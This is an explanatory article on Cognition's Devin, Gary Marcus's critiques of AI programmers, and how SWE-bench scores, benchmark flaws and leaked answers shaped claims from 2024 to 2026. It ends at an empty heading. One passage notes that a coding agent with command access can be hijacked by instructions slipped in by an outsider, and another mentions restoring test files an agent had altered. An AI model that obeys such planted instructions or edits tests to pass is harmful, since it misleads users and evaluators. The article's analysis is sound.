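# Gary Marcus, Devin and the claims for AI software engineers, 2024 to 2026

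## What Cognition claimed for Devin in 2024, and what outsiders found

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, he argued that LLMs would not soon replace programmers. Cognition, a San Francisco company, makes Devin, an AI system for writing software. Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan, all former gold medallists in an international programming olympiad, founded the company in 2023. In December 2026, Cognition (2026) reported a valuation of $78 billion and revenue running at more than $1.4 billion a year.

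Cognition had about ten people when it launched Devin in March 2024, and access was by waiting list. The launch drew wide press coverage and caused much worry among programmers about their jobs.

### The launch claims

*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented the system on 12 March as a "teammate" that could work beside an engineer or finish tasks alone for the engineer to review. Short videos showed Devin building and deploying a website, fixing bugs in other people's code and setting up the training of another AI model. Calling Devin a software engineer implied that it could hold the job, but Wu offered no test of whether it could.

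Cognition also announced that Devin had passed "practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies", in a statement that The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* reproduced that month. The statement didn't name the companies or give the questions, so outsiders had nothing to check. Cognition also said in the statement that Devin had "completed real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace where clients post freelance work, and there was a video for this claim.

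Cognition's last claim was that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems it attempted on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports, where the best earlier result was 1.96%. This was by far the best documented of the four claims.

### What 13.86% measured

An LLM is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is source code, so it can write code as well as prose, but it cannot run code on its own. A coding agent is an LLM connected to ordinary software that runs code for it. This software, called a harness or scaffolding, sends the LLM the task and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The LLM outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the request, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the LLM for its next request. This loop continues until the LLM signals that it has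 finished or the harness reaches a time limit. Devin's tools were a command line, an editor and a web browser, all inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes a run that shows why the loop matters. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had reported a problem and suggested a line of code to fix it. The line was wrong because it used a variable that had not yet been defined. Devin inserted the line as suggested and got an error when it ran the tests. It then corrected the edit and the tests passed, whereas a model that answers only once would have left the error in place.

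Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Users there report bugs or request features in "issues", and programmers propose changes to the code in "pull requests". The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

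For each task, the system being tested receives the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix (438,000 lines on average). It must return a patch, a file that lists which lines to change and how. The evaluators apply the patch and run tests that the system has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. The others, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch has broken nothing else. The system must pass every test to complete the task. The human fixes average about 33 lines in one or two files, and much of the difficulty lies in finding which lines to change.

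Cognition ran Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 tasks, with a limit of 45 minutes each. Devin solved 79 (13.86%). Using a subset was reasonable because chance would move the figure by only about three percentage points either way, far too little to close the gap with 1.96%. To guard against cheating, Cognition removed later versions of the code from Devin's environment, restored any test files that Devin had altered, and inspected the successful runs by hand for signs that Devin had found the real fix online. It also published Devin's patches and its scoring code.

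The comparison with earlier systems is much harder to interpret. Both of the earlier figures belong to Claude 2, an LLM that Anthropic released in 2023. No LLM of the time could read 438,000 lines at once, so Jimenez and colleagues had to choose which files to show it. In the "unassisted" setting, a keyword search picked files that shared words with the issue, and Claude 2 solved 1.96%. The search was poor. At the text limit that gave this result, it found none of the files that the human fix had changed in about 65% of tasks, so the model was mostly trying to repair code it could not see. In the "assisted" setting the researchers supplied exactly the files that the human had edited, and the figure rose to 4.80%. (A footnote to Wu's launch post described all the rival models as assisted, which is true of the second figure and not of the first. The technical report, three days later, had it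 right.)

Claude 2 got one attempt in either setting and could not open another file, run anything or see an error message. Devin could do all of this for up to 45 minutes, and 72% of its successful runs lasted more than ten minutes. Cognition conceded that neither baseline was "strictly comparable" and chose the higher one for its chart. The gap therefore reflects at least the gain from putting an LLM in a loop and the gain from the LLM Devin used, which Cognition's report does not name. A revised version of the SWE-bench paper gives 3.79% for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in the same month as Devin's launch, in the setting where Claude 2 had scored 1.96%. A newer model alone could therefore roughly double the old score. The loop probably accounts for much of the rest, but nobody outside the company could work out how much each contributed.

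The score also has known errors in both directions. Some tasks are close to impossible as set. For example, one test in Django, a web framework, passes only if the program prints an error message whose exact wording the issue never mentions. Devin solved 23 of a sample of 100 tasks when Cognition let it see the final tests. In Devin's favor, its underlying models had presumably seen code from these popular projects in training, as the company acknowledged, though the same holds for the models Devin beat. A project's maintainers might also refuse a patch that passes every test.

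The failures that Cognition published show more about how Devin worked than the percentage does. In one, Devin had to correct how an algebra program compares rounded numbers. It edited the wrong part of the code and changed one comparison operator where four needed changing. In another, it had to add the same option to every dataset in a library. It did several correctly but missed two.

The Pragmatic Engineer pointed out that Devin had got stuck on about six issues in seven. The newsletter considered the result impressive for software but far from an engineer's level, and thought it made Devin look more like an assistant. It also suggested that Cognition had a commercial reason to call Devin an engineer. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, already had more than 1.3 million paying developers, and a start-up that promised only a somewhat better assistant would have struggled to get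 noticed. This is speculation about motive, but it fits the contrast between Cognition's headline and its own technical report, which describes agents as "still in their infancy".

### The Upwork video

The claim about freelance work fared worse. In April 2024 the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs published a long, detailed analysis of the Upwork video and called it a lie in the title. The channel's host has 35 years' experience as a software engineer and uses AI coding tools.

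The dispute starts with what the client asked for in the job posting, which 80 Level (2024) printed in *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*. The client had found a public repository of AI models for spotting road damage and wanted "detailed instructions" for running them on an EC2 instance, a server rented from Amazon. *Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024), a post on the blog of the developer-hiring firm Gun.io, lists what the host thought those instructions must cover: which type of server to rent, which operating system to put on it, how to install four-year-old software, and how to get the images onto the machine and the results off it.

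Cognition's staff gave Devin only the first sentence of the posting, about running the models, and told it to "figure it out", so Devin never received the request for a guide. It is hard to count the missing guide as a failure by Devin. But the video shows Devin doing a different task, so it cannot show that Devin completed the job in the posting.

Devin instead wrote code, hit errors and fixed them, which in the video looks like skilled repair work on somebody else's project. The host looked for the faulty file in the client's repository and could not find it. Devin had created the file, so the bugs it fixed there were its own. None of this coding was necessary. The repository already had working scripts, and the host got the same results in about half an hour by setting up a suitable cloud machine and running "literally two commands with the right paths". The time stamps visible in Devin's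 session ran over many hours and into the next day.

The most serious charge concerned the video's description, which invited viewers to watch Devin get paid for doing work. The footage doesn't show a client accepting the result or paying for it. Wu was slightly more careful in the launch post, writing only that Cognition had tried giving Devin real Upwork jobs and that it "could do those too". Even that claim is too strong for this job if "do" has its ordinary meaning.

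Another complaint, that Cognition had picked a convenient task, is weaker. The words "road damage" are visible in the search box, so someone had searched for this kind of job, but 80 Level remarked that companies routinely choose their examples for promotional material. The host did not accuse Cognition of faking the footage, and granted that Devin "can do some impressive things". According to 80 Level, the client, who also runs a YouTube channel, later posted a separate account of what Devin had got wrong. Programmers who discussed the episode online that month noted that Cognition had not answered the criticism.

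### Early users and investors

People who had used Devin in its first weeks were often more positive, and some of them had invested in Cognition. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, wrote that the demonstrations were not cherry-picked and that Devin was "very impressive in practice". Collison was also an investor in Cognition, which thanked him by name in its launch post. His investment makes his praise weaker evidence than the same words from a stranger, though the praise may still be accurate.

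Other early users had no known stake of this kind. A Bloomberg reporter had Devin build a working website within ten minutes and a version of the video game Pong in about the same time. Mckay Wrigley, a developer and AI enthusiast, used it for half an hour and published the session. *Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* describes another early user, an engineer who asked Devin to copy the text of a website into files. The first attempt covered 6 of 76 pages, and the engineer had to ask for a deeper search. The firm behind the post makes its money placing human developers, but it still judged that Devin did very well at simple tasks with some hand-holding. Nearly all of these were small jobs that started from an empty folder.

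Investors put more money into Cognition without waiting for better evidence. At the end of March, Mollman (2024) reported in *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation* that the company had no real revenue. It had raised $21 million earlier in the year at a $350 million valuation, had since refused offers at $1 billion, and was in talks at up to $2 billion, according to the article. In April the venture firm Founders Fund, which had led the first round, led another of $175 million at a $2 billion valuation. Mollman quotes the venture capitalist David Sacks, who liked Devin's approach to new projects and said it was "gonna demo really well", but expected far more difficulty in "existing code bases", where most professional programming happens.

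### Two trials on everyday work

Cognition opened Devin to general customers in December 2024, and outsiders soon published detailed reports on it. The fullest came from three members of Answer.AI, a small AI research company. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* that they gave it 20 tasks from their own work, of which 14 failed, 3 succeeded and 3 were inconclusive.

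For their first task, one of them asked Devin to move data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation of both services, guided its user menu by menu through getting access credentials, and produced a correct spreadsheet, though its code was wordy. The task took about an hour, but only a few minutes of the user's time.

A typical failure came later, when a team member wanted an existing app to warn users if a value they typed conflicted with one already in the database. After several hours of working through Devin's attempts, the team member gave up and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. In one of the inconclusive cases, the team asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that does not allow this. Devin spent more than a day on it and invented features that Railway does not have.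 A human engineer would probably have reported within an hour that it could not be done.

The appendix lists every task, and sorting them by type supports Sacks's guess. All three successes were new projects or background research. Of the nine tasks that involved reviewing, debugging or changing existing code, seven failed and two were inconclusive. The team was bothered most by being unable to predict the outcome. Tasks that looked much like the early successes failed, so a user could not simply learn what Devin was good for and keep to that. The three team members preferred Cursor, an AI code editor in which the programmer stays in charge of each step.

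An engineer at Liquid AI, another AI company, had reached a similar verdict a few weeks earlier. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes ten tasks on the company's chat application, which cost $212 in total. Devin fully succeeded only at the simplest, writing a stand-in for a database so that tests could run without the real one. On a second task, it produced a usable draft that the engineer finished. It produced nothing usable on the other eight, even after rounds of correction, and the engineer found it slower and less accurate than working directly with Claude.

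If the 20 tasks had been a random sample of programming work, 3 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, and 1 in 10 with almost anything below 45%. In fact, the testers picked the tasks, wrote the instructions and judged the results, and nobody gave the same list to another agent or a junior programmer for comparison. Answer.AI's list also relied heavily on the company's own programming tools, which few outsiders use and which would have appeared only rarely in an LLM's training data. Hamel Husain named this as one reason for the trouble, although the team had supplied plenty of documentation. Answer.AI's 15% therefore does not confirm Cognition's 13.86%, despite the similar figures.

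Trials like these can test a sweeping claim. Cognition had advertised Devin as an engineer that could take on work independently, and two teams of experienced programmers, who used it on their current jobs as paying customers would, mostly ended up doing the work themselves. They could also judge things that SWE-bench does not measure, such as whether the code was readable and how much of their time supervision took, and Devin did badly on both. But the trials covered only one winter, and the engineer at Liquid AI, who had spent $212 and got one accepted change, thought Devin could be "a lot better in the next 6 months".

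## What Marcus argued about AI programmers in 2024 and 2025

No known statement by Marcus from 2024 names Devin or Cognition, but his general views on AI programming are well documented and predate Devin's launch. In August 2023, in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, he argued that generative AI might never earn enough to justify the prices investors were paying for it. He made a partial exception for programming. He thought coders would "remain happy with generative AI assistance" because automatic completion suits their work and they are trained to find and fix its frequent errors. But he thought LLMs were poorly suited for use inside larger engineered systems because their behavior changed from month to month.

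So Marcus accepted early on that LLMs were useful to programmers, and his later posts were about how useful they were, and to whom. He was too pessimistic about revenue. The whole industry's revenue was then rumored to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and he called a thousandfold rise possible but "mighty speculative". Cognition alone now reports more revenue than that rumored industry total, though this doesn't settle whether the valuations are sound.

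### The "10x" post and its studies

In autumn 2024, probably in October, Marcus published *Sorry, GenAI is NOT going to 10x computer programming*. He wrote that enthusiasts had spent 18 months promising that generative AI would make programmers ten times as productive. Citing four studies, he argued that the data now showed modest gains, along with some bugs and security problems.

The least favorable study came from Uplevel, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Uplevel looked at about 800 developers and found that those with GitHub Copilot finished work no faster and introduced 41% more bugs. It had not assigned Copilot at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

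Marcus slightly misreported the most favorable study. Economists at MIT, Microsoft and elsewhere gave Copilot to a random selection of nearly 5,000 developers at three companies and found that those who used it completed 26% more pull requests. Marcus gave this as the gain for junior developers, but it is the average for all developers. Juniors gained more and seniors less. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%, and even the top of that range is far below a tenfold gain.

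The other two studies are weaker evidence. GitClear, which sells tools for analyzing code, examined 153 million changed lines and found that programmers were rewriting or deleting a growing share of new code within two weeks. GitClear could not tell which lines an AI had written, so it showed only that the trend coincided with the spread of AI tools. Marcus also cited an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code. The best-known such experiment, at Stanford, had 47 participants and used a model older than ChatGPT. Together, the four studies support Marcus's title, but none of them tested a coding agent.

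Marcus explained the small gains by arguing that a tenfold improvement "requires deep conceptual understanding", which he thought generative AI lacked. He credited the idea to the AI researcher François Chollet. A simpler explanation is that programmers also spend time on meetings, design, review and waiting for other teams. If writing code takes 30% of the working week, a tool that writes it instantly makes the programmer only about 1.4 times as productive (1 divided by 0.7). A tenfold improvement would require removing 90% of all the work, so a tool that only suggests code could not achieve it, however good its suggestions were. A coding agent might, if it also took over testing and debugging.

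Programmers on Hacker News disagreed widely about the post, and their estimates of the gain from AI ranged from 20–30% to 30-fold. One experienced programmer reported building a first version of a project in 16 hours, when a similar one had taken 80 a few years earlier. Another called the attack on "10x" a cheap shot, because the claim had always been vague. Several reported large gains on small private projects but little at work, where other teams and old systems held them up. These are impressions, and programmers can misjudge their own speed badly. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a trial by the research group METR in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

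### Deadlines for 2025 and 2027

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, announced a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage bet that it would. One task is to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert, without just combining existing libraries. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins, so the bet favors Brundage only if he is more than 91% sure of winning. Both asked readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

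Marcus had earlier forecast that AI would still be unable to do the coding task in 2029. The creator of a later prediction market, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, softened the wording because "bug-free" was "untestable". The change was reasonable. Human teams don't reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug either, so an AI could fail the literal test and still do most of a programmer's job. Traders put the chance of success at 80%.

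The length has since become the easy part of Marcus's standard to meet. In 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison described a basic renderer, the part of a browser that draws web pages, which one engineer and one coding agent had produced in three days. It had 20,000 lines of code but would not have met the standard, because an image was missing when Willison tried it and the person directing the agent was a skilled engineer.

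Marcus's forecasts for 2025 were easier to check. On 1 January, in *Review of past predictions*, he wrote that companies would hype AI agents "endlessly" all year but that the agents would be "far from reliable", except possibly in "very narrow" uses. He expected AI to replace less than 10% of the workforce that year, and probably less than 5%. He also predicted that no single system would complete more than four of the ten tasks in the bet by December.

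The computer scientist Cal Newport largely agreed with Marcus about agents after 2025 ended. *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu. But Newport made an exception for programming, because other kinds of work had no equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which are coding agents. Newport had interviewed Marcus, so his verdict is not fully independent. Marcus's forecast about agents therefore held for most office work. It holds for programming only if the whole profession counts as a "very narrow" use, which is a stretch.

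### The lunch app

In February 2025 Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist who had never written code, described building apps by telling an AI what he wanted. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had just named this practice "vibe coding", in which the user describes the software and accepts the code after reading little or none of it. One of Roose's apps, LunchBox Buddy, suggested lunches from a photograph of the fridge. Marcus (2025) set out most of his case against AI programmers on 2 March in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*.

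Marcus first questioned whether the AI's work was original. Programs that turn a photograph of a fridge into recipes were already on the web, and he quickly found one on GitHub called Deep-food. The AI had presumably trained on such code, so Roose might have been watching what Marcus called "regurgitation rather than generalization", meaning that the AI was reproducing known programs rather than writing new ones.

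This is an old theme in his work. *Mama, don't let your kids grow up to be Vibe Coders!* (2025) quotes a passage from August 2025 in which he recalled experiments from 1998 where neural networks failed to carry a general rule beyond their training examples. In one, a network learned to copy binary numbers from even examples only, which all end in 0. When given an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end, although a person would have seen at once that the rule was to copy every digit.

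Marcus was right that the lunch app is a poor test. Deep-food's existence doesn't prove that the AI copied it, but if copying could explain the demonstration, then it is weak evidence of any greater ability. Devin also struggled with Answer.AI's own little-used programming tools, which fits his argument. It is less clear how much this matters for jobs. A commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out that many programmers outside the technology industry build routine record-keeping and reporting systems, which closely resemble thousands of others. Another commenter had asked an LLM for a program to test an old, badly documented chip design. That exact program was almost certainly not in the training data, yet it ran on the first attempt and, after some debugging, saved the commenter most of a day. Combining familiar pieces in new ways may be enough for a good deal of paid work.

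Marcus next raised what he calls the 80:20 problem, that getting a system 80% right is often easy but getting the last 20% right is extremely hard. He compared coding tools to driverless cars, which had been stuck at that stage for decades, and predicted that errors in automatically written code would "likely persist for decades", especially in genuinely new systems. Taken literally, this is a safe forecast, because code written by people has always contained errors. The tools' commercial value depends on whether finding and fixing the errors costs less than writing the program by hand. In early 2025 it often didn't, as the Answer.AI team had found with Devin.

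He also argued that debugging code is harder than writing it, and that maintaining it years later is harder still. Someone who cannot program cannot fix the lunch app when the photo recognition goes wrong or an outside service stops responding. Marcus granted that this hardly matters for a lunch app. But a faulty program that sends emails on its own could do real harm, and he doubted that non-programmers would get such tools working well enough for general use.

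He therefore forecast that big projects would need software architects who know what they are doing for "another decade or two and probably more". He feared that columns like Roose's would put children off learning to program and leave the United States short of programmers. He cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2016 had urged hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Nine years later, by Marcus's account, AI had not replaced a single radiologist. The comparison is a fair warning against planning education around a forecast, but it is weaker as evidence about programming, because a computer can run code and check much of it within seconds.

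### Debugging, debt and declining traffic

Marcus wrote about debugging again on 16 April 2025, in a post that Philip Rubin's *AI Reading List* records with the subtitle "AI agents will change the world. But not this year." Microsoft researchers had tested how well LLMs could find and repair bugs when given a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows what its variables contain. Marcus relied on an Ars Technica article about the study. The article advised anyone who expected agents to replace most programmers within months to "adjust their expectations". The best system, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48.4% of 300 tasks from a smaller version of SWE-bench.

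A tool that fails on half of its repairs cannot work unsupervised, so the study supported what Marcus said about the AI programmers of the time. It was less useful for predicting how long that limit would last. Thirteen months earlier, Devin had solved 13.86% of its sample of the full benchmark. The two sets of tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they gave no sign that progress had stopped.

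By August, Marcus was criticizing coding agents directly. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) wrote that they seemed to be piling up technical debt, the later work that programmers create by taking shortcuts now. He also wrote that the agents produced large amounts of copied code that was hard to debug. He quoted Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, who compared AI to a "brand new credit card" for this kind of debt. The post gives no measurement of how much debt agents add or how much of it strict code review would prevent.

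That month Marcus also wrote about security with the security researcher Nathan Hamiel. *Mama, don't let your kids grow up to be Vibe Coders!* quotes their main warning, that LLMs and coding agents were radically increasing the number of places an attacker can exploit. They wrote that it would be safest to avoid coding agents altogether, but doubted that many developers would resist them. They advised developers who did use them to treat them as "lazy, intoxicated robots". Even a competent agent is dangerous if it can run any command on a programmer's machine and an outsider manages to slip it instructions, and a more capable agent could do more damage.

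In autumn 2025 Marcus thought that customers were starting to agree with him. In *Is vibe coding dying?* he said he had told readers "in October and in March" that software made by amateurs with LLMs "would never be remotely reliable". His earlier claims were weaker. The "10x" post was about the productivity of working programmers, and in the March post he had allowed for exceptions in very narrow uses. In the new post he still accepted vibe coding for demonstrations and for "something very familiar".

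His evidence was a chart showing that use of vibe-coding services had been falling for months. Barclays also found that traffic to v0, a service that builds websites from descriptions, had dropped 64% since May and traffic to its rival Lovable 40%, according to dev.ua's *Is the Vibe coding hype over?* But web traffic is a poor measure of whether a product works. Lovable's founder replied with internal data showing that the number of paying users rose every month, the newsletter Agent Pulse reported. Quartz listed Cursor among the tools that had lost 30% to 50% of their peak web traffic, but the same article put the annual revenue of Cursor's maker at $500 million. Developers install Cursor on their computers, so they can use it all day without visiting its website. The falling traffic probably shows that many curious amateurs had tried these services and left, which gives some support to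 Marcus's argument about amateurs but almost none to his argument about professionals.

### Why small errors add up

Marcus's most general argument was that no amount of refinement would make LLM agents dependable. In the April post he wrote that the only way past "sometimes it works, sometimes it doesn't" AI was "to change the paradigm". By August he had named neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs, as the replacement, and could not see how agents would succeed without it. He expected agents to become one of humanity's greatest time-savers eventually, but seriously doubted that LLMs would be their foundation.

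He borrowed the arithmetic behind this from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had remarked that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest". Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, that each step is independent of the others, and that one error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing *n* steps is then 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

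- after 69 steps, about 50%
- after 100 steps, about 37%
- after 5,000 steps, less than one in a billion billion.

Halving the LLM's error rate to 0.5% still leaves only about a one in 80 billion chance of completing 5,000 steps. Marcus also pointed to a test by the company Penrose in which AI systems tracked account balances through a year of real business data, and their errors tended to build up.

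The weak point is the assumption that one error ruins the task. A coding agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries again, as Devin did with the undefined variable in scikit-learn. If tests let the agent catch and repair 99% of its errors, only one step in 10,000 leaves a lasting fault, and the chance of completing 5,000 steps rises to about 61%. If it repairs 99.9% of them, the chance is 95%, but if it repairs only 90%, the chance is below 1%. Success on a long task therefore depends heavily on how good the tests are.

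The assumption of independence is also questionable, and it can make an agent look less or more reliable than it is. Errors may cluster in a few hard tasks. An agent that gets every step wrong on one task in a hundred, and none wrong on the rest, also has an average error rate of 1%, but it completes 99% of its tasks. Repairs can also fail together. If an agent misunderstands what the user wants and bases both the program and its tests on that misunderstanding, every test will pass even though the program is wrong.

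A case from August 2026 shows how good checks can help make AI-written code reliable. Willison (2026) quotes the software entrepreneur Paul Dix on a million-line program that AI had translated from one programming language to another. Over a couple of months, the AI refined the translation into reliable software that now runs on millions of developers' machines. Dix concluded that an AI with proper direction and a system for verifying its work can keep improving complex software "until it just works". As Dix acknowledged, the translators had an unusual advantage because the original program supplied the right answer for every test. Roose had no existing program to test his lunch app against. Someone who asks for new software has to decide what counts as correct, and a person who cannot program may not notice when a test is missing.

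The compounding of errors is a good reason to check an agent's work, but it doesn't show that agents need a new kind of AI. Compilers and test suites are ordinary software, and programmers had used them for decades before LLMs. The Microsoft researchers whose study Marcus had welcomed in April thought their systems debugged badly because training data contains few records of people debugging step by step. They proposed training models on such records, not a new paradigm.

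## How coding agents improved and spread in 2025 and 2026

SWE-bench scores rose fast after Devin's launch. Devin solved 13.86% of its sample in March 2024, and by June 2026 Anthropic had reported 95.0% for its model Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic used a smaller, screened set of tasks, which OpenAI had already abandoned as unreliable.

### SWE-bench after Devin

OpenAI released the screened set, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three software engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks from the full benchmark for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500. Removing impossible tasks raises scores, so Verified results are not directly comparable with Devin's 13.86%. The set is also narrow, since Willison counted 231 of the 500 tasks from a single project, Django.

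Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* collects the Verified scores that Anthropic published for its own models. They start at 22.0% for Claude 3 Opus and reach 81.42% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The early gains were 9 to 16 points each and the last ones less than 4, so progress seemed to be slowing. It then picked up again, and a table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June gives 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Fable 5.

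### Flawed tests and leaked answers

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its older models could not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another, the human programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three although the task describes only one.

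The other problem was that SWE-bench tasks and their fixes are public, so they end up in models' training data. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's model could give the fix, down to the line numbers, from only a task's identification number.

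The flawed tasks in the audit number 82, about 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass them without knowing the answer, an honest score could not go much above 84%. Fable 5 failed only about 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. A strong model can guess some function names from a project's habits, but Fable 5 had probably also memorized some answers. Still, memory is a poor explanation for the whole rise. The benchmark dates from 2023, so Claude 3 Opus could have seen the same fixes in training, and it scored 22.0%.

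Others tried to repair the test. The developers of SWE-bench fixed many tasks that would not run properly. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI describes deleting each project's later history, as Cognition had done for Devin, and cutting off internet access. These measures stop cheating during the test but cannot remove what a model learned in training, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

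OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* concludes that half of the model's apparent skill was leakage, but harder tasks would have lowered the score anyway. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work, as before, and others accept incomplete fixes.

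Newer benchmarks are designed to measure more than whether code passes tests. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, also scores whether a solution is well designed. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of tasks when only function counted and 15.9% when design counted too. Fable 5's score fell less, from 46.5% to 29.1%, which put it first. Project maintainers would also care about design, so the lower figures are probably closer to the share of patches they would accept.

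| Test | System | Tasks solved | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, a quarter of the full set | Devin | 13.86% | March 2024 | Cognition |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3 Opus | 22.0% | October 2024 | Keenable |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.42% | February 2026 | Keenable |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | June 2026 | R&D World |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | June 2026 | R&D World |
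| Senior SWE-Bench, with design | Claude Fable 5 | 29.1% | July 2026 | Ehrenberg |

### Three forecasts from March 2024

Some people had tried to predict this progress when Devin appeared. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote an essay about Devin that month, and one reader predicted in response that an agent would solve 80% of SWE-bench within six months. The reader bet on this at even odds, lost and paid.

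Another reader fitted a curve to the few scores that existed and called the result "very naive". The curve reached 80% by November 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that month, and it scored 80.9% on Verified, which did not exist in March 2024. The curve was for the full benchmark, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A third participant doubted that 80% was possible, because the hidden tests often require a particular function name. OpenAI's audit later identified that as the most common flaw.

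Mowshowitz agreed with an estimate that full automation of software engineering was "at least 3-5 years" away. That means March 2027 at the earliest, so the forecast is still unresolved. It is also cautious, since "at least" sets no latest date.

### Claude Code, Cursor and what became of Devin

In 2025, many programmers began using coding agents every day. Two of the most popular, Anthropic's Claude Code and the editor Cursor, ran the same kind of loop as Devin. They differed from Devin's launch design mainly in where the agent worked and how closely the programmer could watch it.

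Devin worked in a sandbox on a remote computer, and the user could describe a task in a chat window and leave Devin to it. Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a preview in February 2025, runs in a command-line window on the programmer's own computer. By default it asks permission before it edits files or runs most commands, and the programmer can interrupt it at any time. Cursor suggests the next edit while the programmer types. Its agent can also change several files at once and show the changes for the programmer to accept or reject. Close supervision takes time, but it would have cut short a failure like the day Devin spent on an impossible deployment for Answer.AI.

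The designs have since become more alike. Claude Code and Cursor can now also run tasks remotely while the programmer does something else. By December 2024, according to Cognition, users could direct Devin through comments on its pull requests or hand it tasks from their code editor. In April 2025 the company cut Devin's entry price from $500 to $20 a month, and in July it bought Windsurf, an editor that competed with Cursor.

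Programmers say a change in the models mattered too. *November Inflection* (2026), a post on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, dates the turning point to the release of Opus 4.5, especially its use in Claude Code. The post quotes Adam Tornhill, who had programmed for almost four decades and stopped writing code by hand in late 2025. Many others were too busy to try the new models until the Christmas break.

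Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. In February 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of commits (saved changes to projects) on GitHub at about 4%. That is a large share for one product within a year. However, a commit can be a single line, and the figure leaves out code that programmers wrote with AI and saved under their own names.

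Cognition's $1.4 billion a year is also the company's own figure. Many customers evidently find its products worth paying for, but the total doesn't separate Devin from Windsurf or show how often Devin finishes a job without help. Customers' experience has differed from Cognition's descriptions before. In December 2024 the company announced that Devin now "better contributes to existing codebases", but in Answer.AI's trial, published the next month, Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks of that kind. By June 2026 Cognition also had its own benchmark, FrontierCode, on which Fable 5 scored highest among the leading models (corsummit, 2026).

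### METR's two trials

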